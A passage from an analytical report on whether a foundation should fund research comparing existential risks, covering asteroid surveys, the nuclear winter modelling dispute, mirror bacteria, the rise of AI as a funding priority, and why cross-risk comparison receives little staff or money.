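| All but 40 | 96% | 1 in 120,000 |

The last column assumes that the asteroids already found will all miss, and that the undiscovered ones are no more likely to hit than an average one. Both assumptions look sound, since *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports that no known near-Earth object has a meaningful chance of impact and that the undiscovered ones probably have similar orbits. Estimates of the total number are also fairly close. In *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, Tricarico (2016) combined nine surveys and estimated 920, give or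 take 10, while other recent models gave about 1,000.

Barrett assumed that 15 per cent were still undiscovered, so Harris's correction would cut Barrett's estimate of the risk from visible asteroids by more than two-thirds. The most important asteroids for extinction risk are about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. NASA JPL's *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* reports that astronomers believe they have found all of these near the Earth.

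Before the asteroid surveys began, there was about a 1 in 5,000 chance that a large asteroid was on course to hit the Earth within a century. If the surveys had found one on such a course, the estimate would have risen to near certainty, and engineers might have had decades to deflect it. They found none, so they changed only what people know about the risk over the next century or so. The same asteroids could still hit in later centuries unless people keep tracking them and are ready to deflect one.

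The good news about large asteroids shifted effort only to smaller ones. The next target is to find 90 per cent of the potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, about the smallest size that can cause serious destruction across a region. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav and colleagues (2023) estimated that surveys had found 38 per cent of near-Earth asteroids above this size, and that a planned NASA space telescope would raise the share to about 76 per cent. By 2025, surveys had found 11,186, or about 47 per cent.

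That leaves roughly 12,600 to find. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* gives each near-Earth object a 4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year, so the chance that one of the undiscovered ones hits within a century is about 1 in 200. This figure is rough because only three of the 5 million simulated objects hit the Earth. NASA has good reason to look for the remaining objects, since its job includes protecting cities as well as civilisation. But given what the surveys have found, a foundation concerned with existential risk should spend its next dollar on something other than asteroids.

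### Nuclear winter after four decades

Research on nuclear winter has been much less conclusive. Ross (2025) gives a short history in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* The first models, in the early 1980s, simulated a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. Larger studies then softened the most extreme predictions but still found that such a war would cause catastrophic global cooling. Interest faded after the Cold War. In 2007, university scientists resumed the work and began modeling smaller wars as well.

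Much of the present dispute concerns one scenario, in which India and Pakistan use a hundred weapons of 15 kilotons each. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' models of it. A group with members from Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research concluded that the war would cause a global nuclear winter, but a group from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, concluded that it wouldn't.

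The two groups disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fires they would be. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and create a powerful column of rising air, is more likely to carry soot that high than a line of fire moving with the wind.

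Studies on the Rutgers side commonly start with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. A 2026 study from the University of Exeter used the same amount for a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the study found average cooling of about 1 °C across the northern hemisphere in the first year, with falls of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and disruption lasting about six years. The study can't help settle the dispute, because it assumes the amount of soot that the two groups disagree about.

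In the Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues also simulated the earlier steps, including the fireball and the spread of the fire. Only about 6 per cent of the soot, some 200,000 tonnes, reached the stratosphere in their simulation. They found small, short-lived changes in temperature, mostly around the Arctic.

Even if Los Alamos is right about that war, larger wars could be different. A commenter on the EA Forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that Los Alamos studied only weapons of the size used in the India and Pakistan scenario, while the Rutgers group also studied much more powerful thermonuclear weapons. The commenter also mentions a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which didn't estimate how likely firestorms are but thought they could well carry soot high into the atmosphere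 if they formed.

Ross notes that scientists have generally taken sides according to where they work. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because a country can't credibly threaten to attack first if doing so would freeze its own farms. But he says neither side has been politically neutral. Such motives are a reason to check the scientists' work carefully, but they aren't evidence about how high soot rises from a burning city.

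Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their report came out in June 2025. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests, and is especially large for fires and for how people would respond. It did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate how much any particular war would cool the Earth. It criticised many earlier studies for using tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have, and some for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely.

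The committee proposed four standard scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare results. Climate scientists already do this for global warming. But the committee declined to say which of its many recommendations should come first, so a funder would still have to work out which uncertainty to study next.

The United Nations has started its own review of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. A panel of 21 scientists will report to the General Assembly in 2027 on the effects on climate, health, farming and economies (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). According to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, 144 countries voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. One member, Manvendra Dubey, is a scientist at Los Alamos, so the panel includes someone from at least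 one of the sceptical laboratories (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*).

According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, the panel consulted governments and other groups in New York in April 2026 and had a meeting scheduled in Geneva in September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way. Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war still range from none to everyone on Earth, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon.

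Research on nuclear winter has affected policy, but mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. Ross writes that the prospect of severe climate disruption was an important reason countries supported the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, essentially all nuclear-armed countries are modernising or expanding their arsenals. According to defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that American security planners were neglecting nuclear winter.

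The dispute over cooling matters most to the foundation when it affects which measure to fund. Suppose the foundation could fund either emergency food or diplomacy to prevent a war. Food would achieve 10 units if a war would cause severe cooling and 1 if it wouldn't, while diplomacy would achieve 6 and 3 in the same two cases. If both cases are equally likely, food has the higher expected result, 5.5 against 4.5. Perfect information would raise the expected result to 6.5, so the break-even share of the budget for research is 15 per cent. But a study would have to be right more than two times in three to justify switching to diplomacy, and so far nobody has produced a result that both groups of modellers accept.

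### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. Several of them had previously regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

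Immune systems and other natural defences recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. If one escaped from a laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread widely. However, it would also have disadvantages, such as fewer nutrients it could use.

Specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and biosecurity reached this conclusion without building anything dangerous. They combined existing experiments and principles and set out the case in a 299-page technical report, which mainly took their time. Before this work, there was hardly any estimate of the risk, since a funder comparing the usual risks would probably not have considered mirror bacteria. The report did not make a reliable probability estimate possible, but it gave a detailed argument that creating the bacteria could lead to a catastrophe.

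The scientists thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, which gave governments time to act. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by July 2026 nearly everyone agreed that creating it would be a mistake, but preventing it was proving harder than people might expect. Some scientists were campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

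kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, lists other responses. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and in September scientists and regulators met in Singapore to discuss it. Most of this is advice rather than law. British government advisers also stressed the uncertainty, since the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

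Waiting for that uncertainty to disappear would be a mistake, because the most direct test would be to make mirror bacteria. People would lose little by not making them, since the scientists don't want to ban mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicines and can't reproduce by themselves. Even a modest chance of disaster is therefore enough reason not to make the bacteria, and nobody has to settle how they compare with nuclear war as a risk.

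The warning is also unusually credible because some of the scientists were arguing against their own plans. In the nuclear winter dispute, by contrast, the weapons laboratories have reached a conclusion that serves their own interests.

This case counts somewhat against Max's doubt that research will find many more crucial considerations, since mirror bacteria are a clear example of one and the warning came well after 2015. But the people who worked it out included specialists who knew the biology in detail, which fits his scepticism about outsiders. The work was also partly mitigation, because it persuaded scientists to abandon a dangerous goal, which would have helped even if no funder had redirected any money.

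### Why funders turned to AI

AI used to be a speculative entry on lists of risks. In 2017, Barrett named nuclear war and pandemics as present hazards, and put AI with nanotechnology among those that might come later. AI is now the largest item for several funders of work on existential risk. They may have changed their minds because priorities research gave them good arguments, or because they saw what AI systems could do.

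The order of events suggests that arguments influenced the earliest funders of AI safety work. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, no AI system could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject, so anyone who funded the work then was acting mainly on a prediction. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI as the top priority for extra funding, and the tournament ended the month before ChatGPT came out. But AI had already made a lot of visible progress by then, so this shows only that the participants didn't need ChatGPT to persuade them.

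Writers on existential risk worried about nanotechnology as well as AI, but nanotechnology never became a comparable priority, and the tournament had no separate group of experts on it. One explanation is that AI made rapid progress in public while dangerous nanotechnology did not. Another is that the arguments about AI were better, in which case priorities research deserves more of the credit for making AI a priority.

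The influence of the arguments is also hard to separate from that of AI progress within a single funder. A funder who had read the arguments in 2014 might have paid little attention to them until AI improved, while one who saw the improvement without knowing the arguments might have thought only of lost jobs or new products. The sharp change in Metaculus's forecast gave people who already worried about AI a reason to act quickly, but progress alone doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

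A fair way to divide the credit is to ask when each funder would have changed anyway. Suppose a funder began spending $20 million a year on AI safety in 2015 because of the arguments, and would otherwise have begun in 2023 because of ChatGPT. The research then deserves credit for the eight years of early funding, or $160 million, but for none of the spending after that. If a funder began in 2023, the research might deserve very little credit. Grant records show when the money moved, but not what the funder would have done without the research, so somebody would have to ask the people who made the decisions. They may not remember reliably, since people like to think that an argument persuaded them before events did.

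Even the early funding counts as a success for priorities research only if it achieved more than the same money would have achieved against pandemics or nuclear war, and nobody can check whether it did.

### Which risks study can settle

Asteroids are nearly ideal subjects for measurement because there are many of them, they follow well-understood laws of motion, and astronomers can watch them without making an impact more likely. A large asteroid that is safe for the next century will stay safe whatever people decide, whereas a government or an AI company may change its plans when somebody publishes a study of it.

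Researchers can measure some of the things that determine how severe a nuclear winter would be, including how much there is to burn in a modern city, how much soot different materials give off and how high smoke rises from large fires. The National Academies recommend field measurements for this reason. If such measurements showed that very little soot could reach the stratosphere, most of the dispute would disappear. But researchers couldn't learn from them how many weapons a country would fire, whether farmers could plant other crops in time, or whether governments would keep trading food.

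The long dispute is also weaker evidence for the sceptic than it seems. Few scientists worked on the subject for about half of the forty years since the first models, and the summary of the Johns Hopkins report mentions a steep fall in government interest and research funding. The National Academies found too little modelling and testing. The question has stayed unsettled in a small, underfunded field with two hostile camps, and nobody has yet tried a well-funded effort to compare models.

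A single discovery can change more than years of measurement when the hazard doesn't exist yet and people can avoid it by not building something, as with mirror bacteria. This is much less true of AI, because companies and governments expect large benefits from building it. Unlike opponents of mirror bacteria, people who argue that AI is dangerous therefore have to contend with others' reasons for building it and specify which systems are too dangerous.

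Before paying for a study, the foundation can ask what kind of answer is possible. If it wants to know how much food would keep in a warehouse for ten years, measurement should answer the question. If it suspects that a branch of science has overlooked a danger, a few months of work by specialists from several fields might be more useful than a large survey. If the answer depends mainly on what governments will do in a crisis, more study will probably narrow the range of opinion only slightly.

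### Studies that changed nothing

These investigations are a biased sample, because people are much more likely to remember studies that found something new or started a famous argument than reports that confirmed what everyone already believed or that no one read.

The bias can greatly change how much a funder spends on studies. Suppose researchers carry out 100 studies, and five of them lead a funder to work that is three times as cost-effective while the other 95 change nothing. Years later, people remember all five successes and only five of the failures, so studies seem to succeed half the time. A funder who believed this would be willing to spend up to 50 per cent of its budget on the next study. At the true rate of 5 per cent, it should spend at most about 9 per cent.

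Some studies have changed little. Harris's correction cut the estimated number of undiscovered large asteroids by more than half, but the risk was already so small that a funder had little reason to act differently. After the UN's 1988 study of nuclear war, governments still needed another one. The forecasting tournament changed few participants' minds.

A study can also be worth doing even if it doesn't change the plan. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes what may have been the first scientific study of a global catastrophe. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project suspected that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They studied this and found that known physics made it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. The study was still valuable because a different answer would have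 been a reason to cancel the test. A funder should judge a study by what it could have changed, given what people knew at the start, as well as by what it did change.

But that success is little evidence of how reliable such studies are. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would be alive to describe the mistake. As long as people are here to look back, the record will contain no case in which wrongly declaring an extinction risk to be small led to extinction, however often researchers make that error. Studies that overstate a risk are easier to count because people are more likely to survive those errors.

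These cases have another weakness as a defence of priorities research. The asteroid surveys, the climate models and the report on mirror bacteria each dealt with a single hazard and were not designed to compare risks. They show that researchers can sometimes learn a great deal about one risk, which is necessary for comparing it with others, but they don't show that anyone has used a comparison to move money from a worse option to a better one. The closest example is the higher priority funders now give to AI, but that is also where the effect of the research is hardest to separate from other influences.

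Funders could start keeping a better record of how often studies change spending. Before paying for a study, they could write down how they currently rank the risks, which findings would change that ranking, and how much money would then move. A few years later, somebody could compare these notes with the grants the funders made, including grants that followed studies with dull results. This method doesn't require a forecast of extinction, and even a few dozen entries would give a less biased estimate than any number of famous cases.

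## Why the question is seldom asked, and who pays for the research

Few people have the job of comparing one existential risk with another. The best count of such work covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 the movement devoted 89 per cent of its work on setting priorities to choosing among projects within a single cause, 9 per cent to ranking whole causes, such as animal welfare and global health, and only 2 per cent to comparing particular projects across causes.

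### What the 2 per cent measures

Rethink Priorities got these figures by estimating how many full-time staff ten organisations had on each kind of work. It used public staff lists and asked some of the organisations to check the results.

| | Within one cause | Ranking causes | Projects across causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 198 | 20 | 4 |
| Share | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Share without the Global Priorities Institute | 96% | 2% | 2% |

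The last row leaves out an Oxford institute that closed in July 2025. The institute did about four-fifths of the work on ranking causes, and the other nine organisations together had the equivalent of fewer than four people doing that work.

The within-cause column counts people broadly. It includes 45 grantmakers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder, and all the research staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whether or not they were studying priorities. Leaving out both groups would raise the 2 per cent only to about 3. Rethink Priorities also put all five relevant staff at 80,000 Hours in that column, because 80,000 Hours had just decided to concentrate on AI. Until then, about four of the five had been ranking causes or comparing work across them.

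These figures pose a more serious problem for the foundation with $100 million because Rethink Priorities treats all global catastrophic risks as one cause. It therefore counts a comparison of AI with pandemics as within-cause work, just like a comparison of two malaria programmes, so the 2 per cent doesn't measure how much people compare risks.

The staff numbers give a rough limit on how many people compared one risk with another. At least 87 of the 198 within-cause staff worked on global catastrophic risks. Of those, 55 worked only on AI and two only on nuclear weapons. The other 30 were at Open Philanthropy, and Rethink Priorities doesn't report how many of them made such comparisons.

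Only one entry clearly describes a comparison between risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, devoted about a twentieth of one full-time job, or roughly one working day a month, to questions such as how to divide a fund among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. It had five full-time staff choosing projects on AI or nuclear weapons separately.

Comparisons between risks may get little research without being neglected. One good comparison of three risks could guide hundreds of grants, while somebody has to assess each grant individually, so the best split might well put far more effort into assessing grants. The best split also depends on whether cost-effectiveness varies more between risks or between measures against the same risk. Suppose the best measure against pandemics achieves 50 times as much per dollar as a typical one, while the best measures against AI, pandemics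 and nuclear war differ only threefold. A funder would then gain more from studying the measures against one risk than from comparing the three. Rethink Priorities suspects that the movement is dividing its research badly, but it also recommends measuring these differences and calculating the value of information for each kind of research, which would test that suspicion.

### Closed institutes

Oxford University used to host two of the main centres for this kind of thinking. Nick Bostrom ran one of them, the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, where researchers helped develop the ideas of existential risk, AI alignment and information hazards. According to the institute's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty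 decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The faculty has not made its reasons public, as Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* points out. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in its final report, according to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, but that is one side's account. Still, the institute wasn't allowed to raise money, so it can't have closed simply because donors, who had earlier included Elon Musk, lost interest.

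The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its published history of its work gives no reason for the closure. The institute expects other researchers to continue parts of its work and has left its research agendas online for them.

### Funds that covered several risks

Small donors have also lost two funds that could divide their money among risks. More than 2,000 people gave to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which has granted over $3.5 million since August 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview is closing the fund because running a public fund across causes takes sustained attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors.

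Starting in 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers write in *Closing the LTFF* that they decided to step back and that they thought donors had trusted them personally. EA Funds, which hosted the fund, has started a Transformative AI Fund instead. For now, the new fund will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it involves AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them.

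A fund with a nuclear specialist on its staff might have found more nuclear projects worth supporting. When a funder's staff specialise in one risk, it is hard to tell whether the other risks offer few good projects or nobody has looked for any.

The closures have left another fund with a decision much like the foundation's. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on the two closing funds to choose its grants. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organisation approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one was ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can might give that fund some of the donations it receives from October 2026, but it doesn't expect to give it all of them. It will hold the rest until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

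This is a real funder keeping a reserve while it waits for a study. If it holds the money for six months, the loss is about 2 per cent under Ord's forecast of transformative AI and about 13 per cent under Halstead's forecast of an automated coder. A 2 per cent loss is small compared with the benefit of choosing a better fund, but the evaluations would have to be quite accurate to justify losing 13 per cent.

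The field has lost two funds that covered several risks, but some remain, so donors can still find someone to make the comparison for them. Founders Pledge has a fund for global catastrophic risks, which Giving What We Can lists as an option but hasn't evaluated. Founders Pledge has published research on advanced AI and a guide to biological risks, and its fund managers recommended a $2.5 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment for a project called "Averting Armageddon".

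### A fund built on comparisons

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The model behind it works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much good each fund does with its next dollar, and how quickly that falls as the fund gets more money.
2. Divide the effects among six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and calculate them under eight attitudes to risk.
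3. Score each fund under 14 worldviews, which differ on matters such as how much animals or distant generations count.
4. Combine the scores using nine different methods and average the recommended splits.

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that by the first distribution, the fund had more than $700,000 to divide. This was less than half a per cent of the $200 million budget that the model's recommended split assumes.

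Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* is weakest on the foundation's question. On its website, the researchers say they have less confidence in how they divide money among catastrophic risks than in their other splits, because it depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk each one poses. Experts and superforecasters couldn't agree on these numbers after four months of argument.

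A rough input to the model can also matter less than it seems. Rethink Priorities reduces the estimated value of all work outside AI by 40 per cent, to allow for the chance that AI makes it pointless. It chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. When a reader objected that the figure might be too low, Rethink Priorities replied that even a 90 per cent reduction wouldn't move much more money to AI. If so, a careful study of the number would be worth little to this fund. But the reply also gives some reason to doubt the model, because a 90 per cent chance that other work comes to nothing ought to matter a great deal to most donors.

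Another reader asked whether the model could recommend paying for research to reduce its main uncertainties. Rethink Priorities answered that the model doesn't yet include research as an option, but that it may be added. So Rethink Priorities can't yet use its model, the most elaborate comparison of causes, to decide how much to spend on such research.

### Arguing for the whole category

People seldom compare existential risks, partly because writers have been trying to convince people who doubt that human extinction deserves any special attention. Those doubters won't care whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause it. To convince them, a philosopher has to argue that existential risks as a whole deserve attention, which doesn't require ranking them.

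The Global Priorities Institute's list of publications supports this explanation. It includes many papers on whether the long-run future should dominate our decisions, on tiny probabilities of enormous value, and on whether reducing extinction risk is unusually cost-effective. Judging by the titles, none compares AI with pandemics or nuclear war. A 2021 report on the cost-effectiveness of detecting near-Earth objects comes closest, but it covers only one hazard.

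But the institute set out to answer foundational questions, so its list is weaker evidence about everyone else. Ord listed his estimates for the different risks side by side in *The Precipice*, and 80,000 Hours has published rankings of problems for years. Both reached many more readers than most academic papers do. Yet Ord's table gives only probabilities, which readers can easily mistake for a ranking of where to give.

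### Specialists and single-risk budgets

Researchers are also much better placed to study one risk than to compare several. Virologists have their own departments, journals and conferences. Somebody who compares AI with nuclear war has to follow several fields and will know less about each than its specialists do. Comparing risks is also harder methodologically, because the uncertain probability of each risk no longer cancels out. Rethink Priorities replies that this difficulty is no reason to study only one side, because the comparison then stays as uncertain as before.

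Rethink Priorities thinks history also played a part. In its account, early members of the movement chose causes largely based on the available research and the cities and universities they lived near. Organisations then hired staff and raised money for each cause separately, and the divisions became permanent. The same could easily happen within existential risk. A foundation with separate AI and biosecurity teams will get a list of good grants from each, and neither team has much reason to recommend the other's grants.

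Barrett identified a corresponding problem with funding in 2017, when no well-funded organisation had reducing global catastrophic risk at the lowest cost as its main aim. Many decision makers each control a small part of the problem and have other goals too. NASA can look for asteroids but has no mandate to prevent pandemics. Barrett counts Walmart among these decision makers because a large retailer's decisions about its products can affect how well society copes with a disaster.

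This explanation doesn't fit every case. Barrett himself mentions Open Philanthropy, which could fund work on any of these risks and was giving away about $750 million a year across all its causes by 2025. The smaller funds could also move money freely, but they couldn't afford much research. The Emerging Challenges Fund, for example, gave away less than $1 million a year. At the 17 per cent break-even share from the two-risk example, it could have spent at most about $150,000 a year on research, less than one researcher costs in Rethink Priorities' funder-influence model.

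### Who benefits from a published comparison

Even funders who could afford a comparison may prefer to let somebody else pay for it. Once researchers publish their findings, everyone can use them, including funders who contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of thing a public good, and people tend to pay too little for it.

The two-risk example shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose ten foundations have $10 million each, and a study that is right 80 per cent of the time costs $5 million. Each foundation would pay up to about $1.7 million, so none would buy the study alone. Together they should be willing to pay nearly $17 million, more than three times its price. They could share the cost, but each would do best if the others paid.

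Rethink Priorities is in roughly this position. It charges nothing for managing the Cross-Cause Fund or for its online tool that turns a donor's values into a recommended split, and it says the work depends completely on donations. Individual donors paid for the research behind both. Funders who care about malaria or AI can pay for research on that cause, but comparative research needs donors who haven't chosen a cause or are willing to learn that they chose the wrong one.

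The researchers' other income could also affect what they study. Rethink Priorities has received grants from the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, and it uses its model to recommend how much donors should give to funds run by both. It discloses this and says it takes no part in their grant decisions and assesses the funds independently. There is no sign that the grants changed its results, but there are so few possible funders that a group comparing causes will probably have to assess some of its own.

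Large funders can avoid the public-good problem by doing the research privately. Open Philanthropy had the equivalent of one or two people ranking causes, partly through internal exercises, so funders probably compare causes more than the published literature suggests. Smaller funders can't learn from these comparisons unless they see the reasoning. Even private comparisons may be informal. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that people often make decisions across causes by intuition, theoretical argument or a rough division between categories. His organisation raises money for the alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but the single day a month at Longview fits his description.

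### Fear of sounding unsure

Advocates may also worry that open doubt about priorities will weaken their case. A campaigner who tells a minister that engineered pandemics are an emergency doesn't want the next visitor to say that researchers still can't tell whether the money should go to preventing them. The worry is reasonable, because industries have used calls for more study to delay regulation.

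There is little direct evidence that this keeps people from comparing risks. Some members of the effective altruism movement complain about social pressure to hold certain beliefs and about attachment to past decisions. Rethink Priorities mentions the related danger that an organisation may lose donors and public support if it ranks a popular cause low. These incentives are plausible, but neither account shows that anyone dropped a comparison because of them. People have also published awkward comparisons without obvious harm. Ord, for example, put nuclear war far below AI and engineered pandemics in a book for the general public.

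### Urgency and the obvious answer

People who expect transformative AI within a few years have a better reason not to ask the question: on the faster forecasts, a two-year study isn't worth having even if it is free. EA Funds makes a similar case for giving new AI groups their first small grants quickly. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to spend, and her argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use the money.

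The forecast is also a reason to study priorities now. If a tenth of the lower figure went to existential risk, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, and a comparison that made this money 1 per cent more effective would be worth $37 million a year. A small team could do that work while EA Funds makes its grants, because the money for which guidance matters most hasn't arrived yet.

Another, more innocent explanation is that people have thought about the question and consider the answer obvious. A funder who is confident enough that one risk should come first gains nothing from a study, and many people now seem that confident about AI. 80,000 Hours has decided to concentrate on it, and both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave it the largest share of extra money. If they are right, funders don't need another comparison before making the next grant.

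Rethink Priorities doesn't believe the claim, which it often hears, that one cause is clearly better than all others. It argues that putting everything into one cause requires extreme confidence about values, effects and attitudes to risk, and that diminishing returns will change which cause is best as money arrives. The point about diminishing returns is the strongest for existential risks, because a funder can be sure that the next grant should go to AI safety without knowing where a much larger sum should go.

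Separate specialists, separate budgets and the need to defend the whole category explain much better than urgency or an obvious answer why people compared the risks so little before AI became the leading concern. Barrett raised the question in 2017, and some of the arguments he cited for the whole category date back to 1991. Confidence about AI may explain why people haven't taken up the question since.

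### Government assessments

Governments ought to be able to solve some of these problems, because they can pay for public goods and already spend money on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear security. Barrett suggests that a credible comparison could help agencies move money from programmes that achieve little to ones that achieve more. It could also influence companies that want a good reputation and researchers choosing what to study.

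The United States is the main counterexample to the claim that nobody asks. Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in the same 2022 Act that defined existential risk, and the research organisation RAND produced one in 2024. It considers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change together rather than in separate studies.

It is unclear whether the assessment has moved any money. RAND prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security, which doesn't set NASA's budget for finding asteroids or the health agencies' budgets for vaccines. Congress sets those in separate spending bills, drafted by different subcommittees. A member who wanted to move $50 million from asteroid surveys to pandemic defences would have to persuade one subcommittee to give up the money and another to accept it for that purpose. A budget proposal that cut one of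 these programmes and increased another because of the assessment would be good evidence of influence.

The Cross-Cause Fund passes that test on a much smaller scale, because its model directly determines who gets the money. Its first $700,000 went to animal welfare and global health as well as catastrophic risks, so only part of it depended on how AI compares with pandemics or nuclear war.
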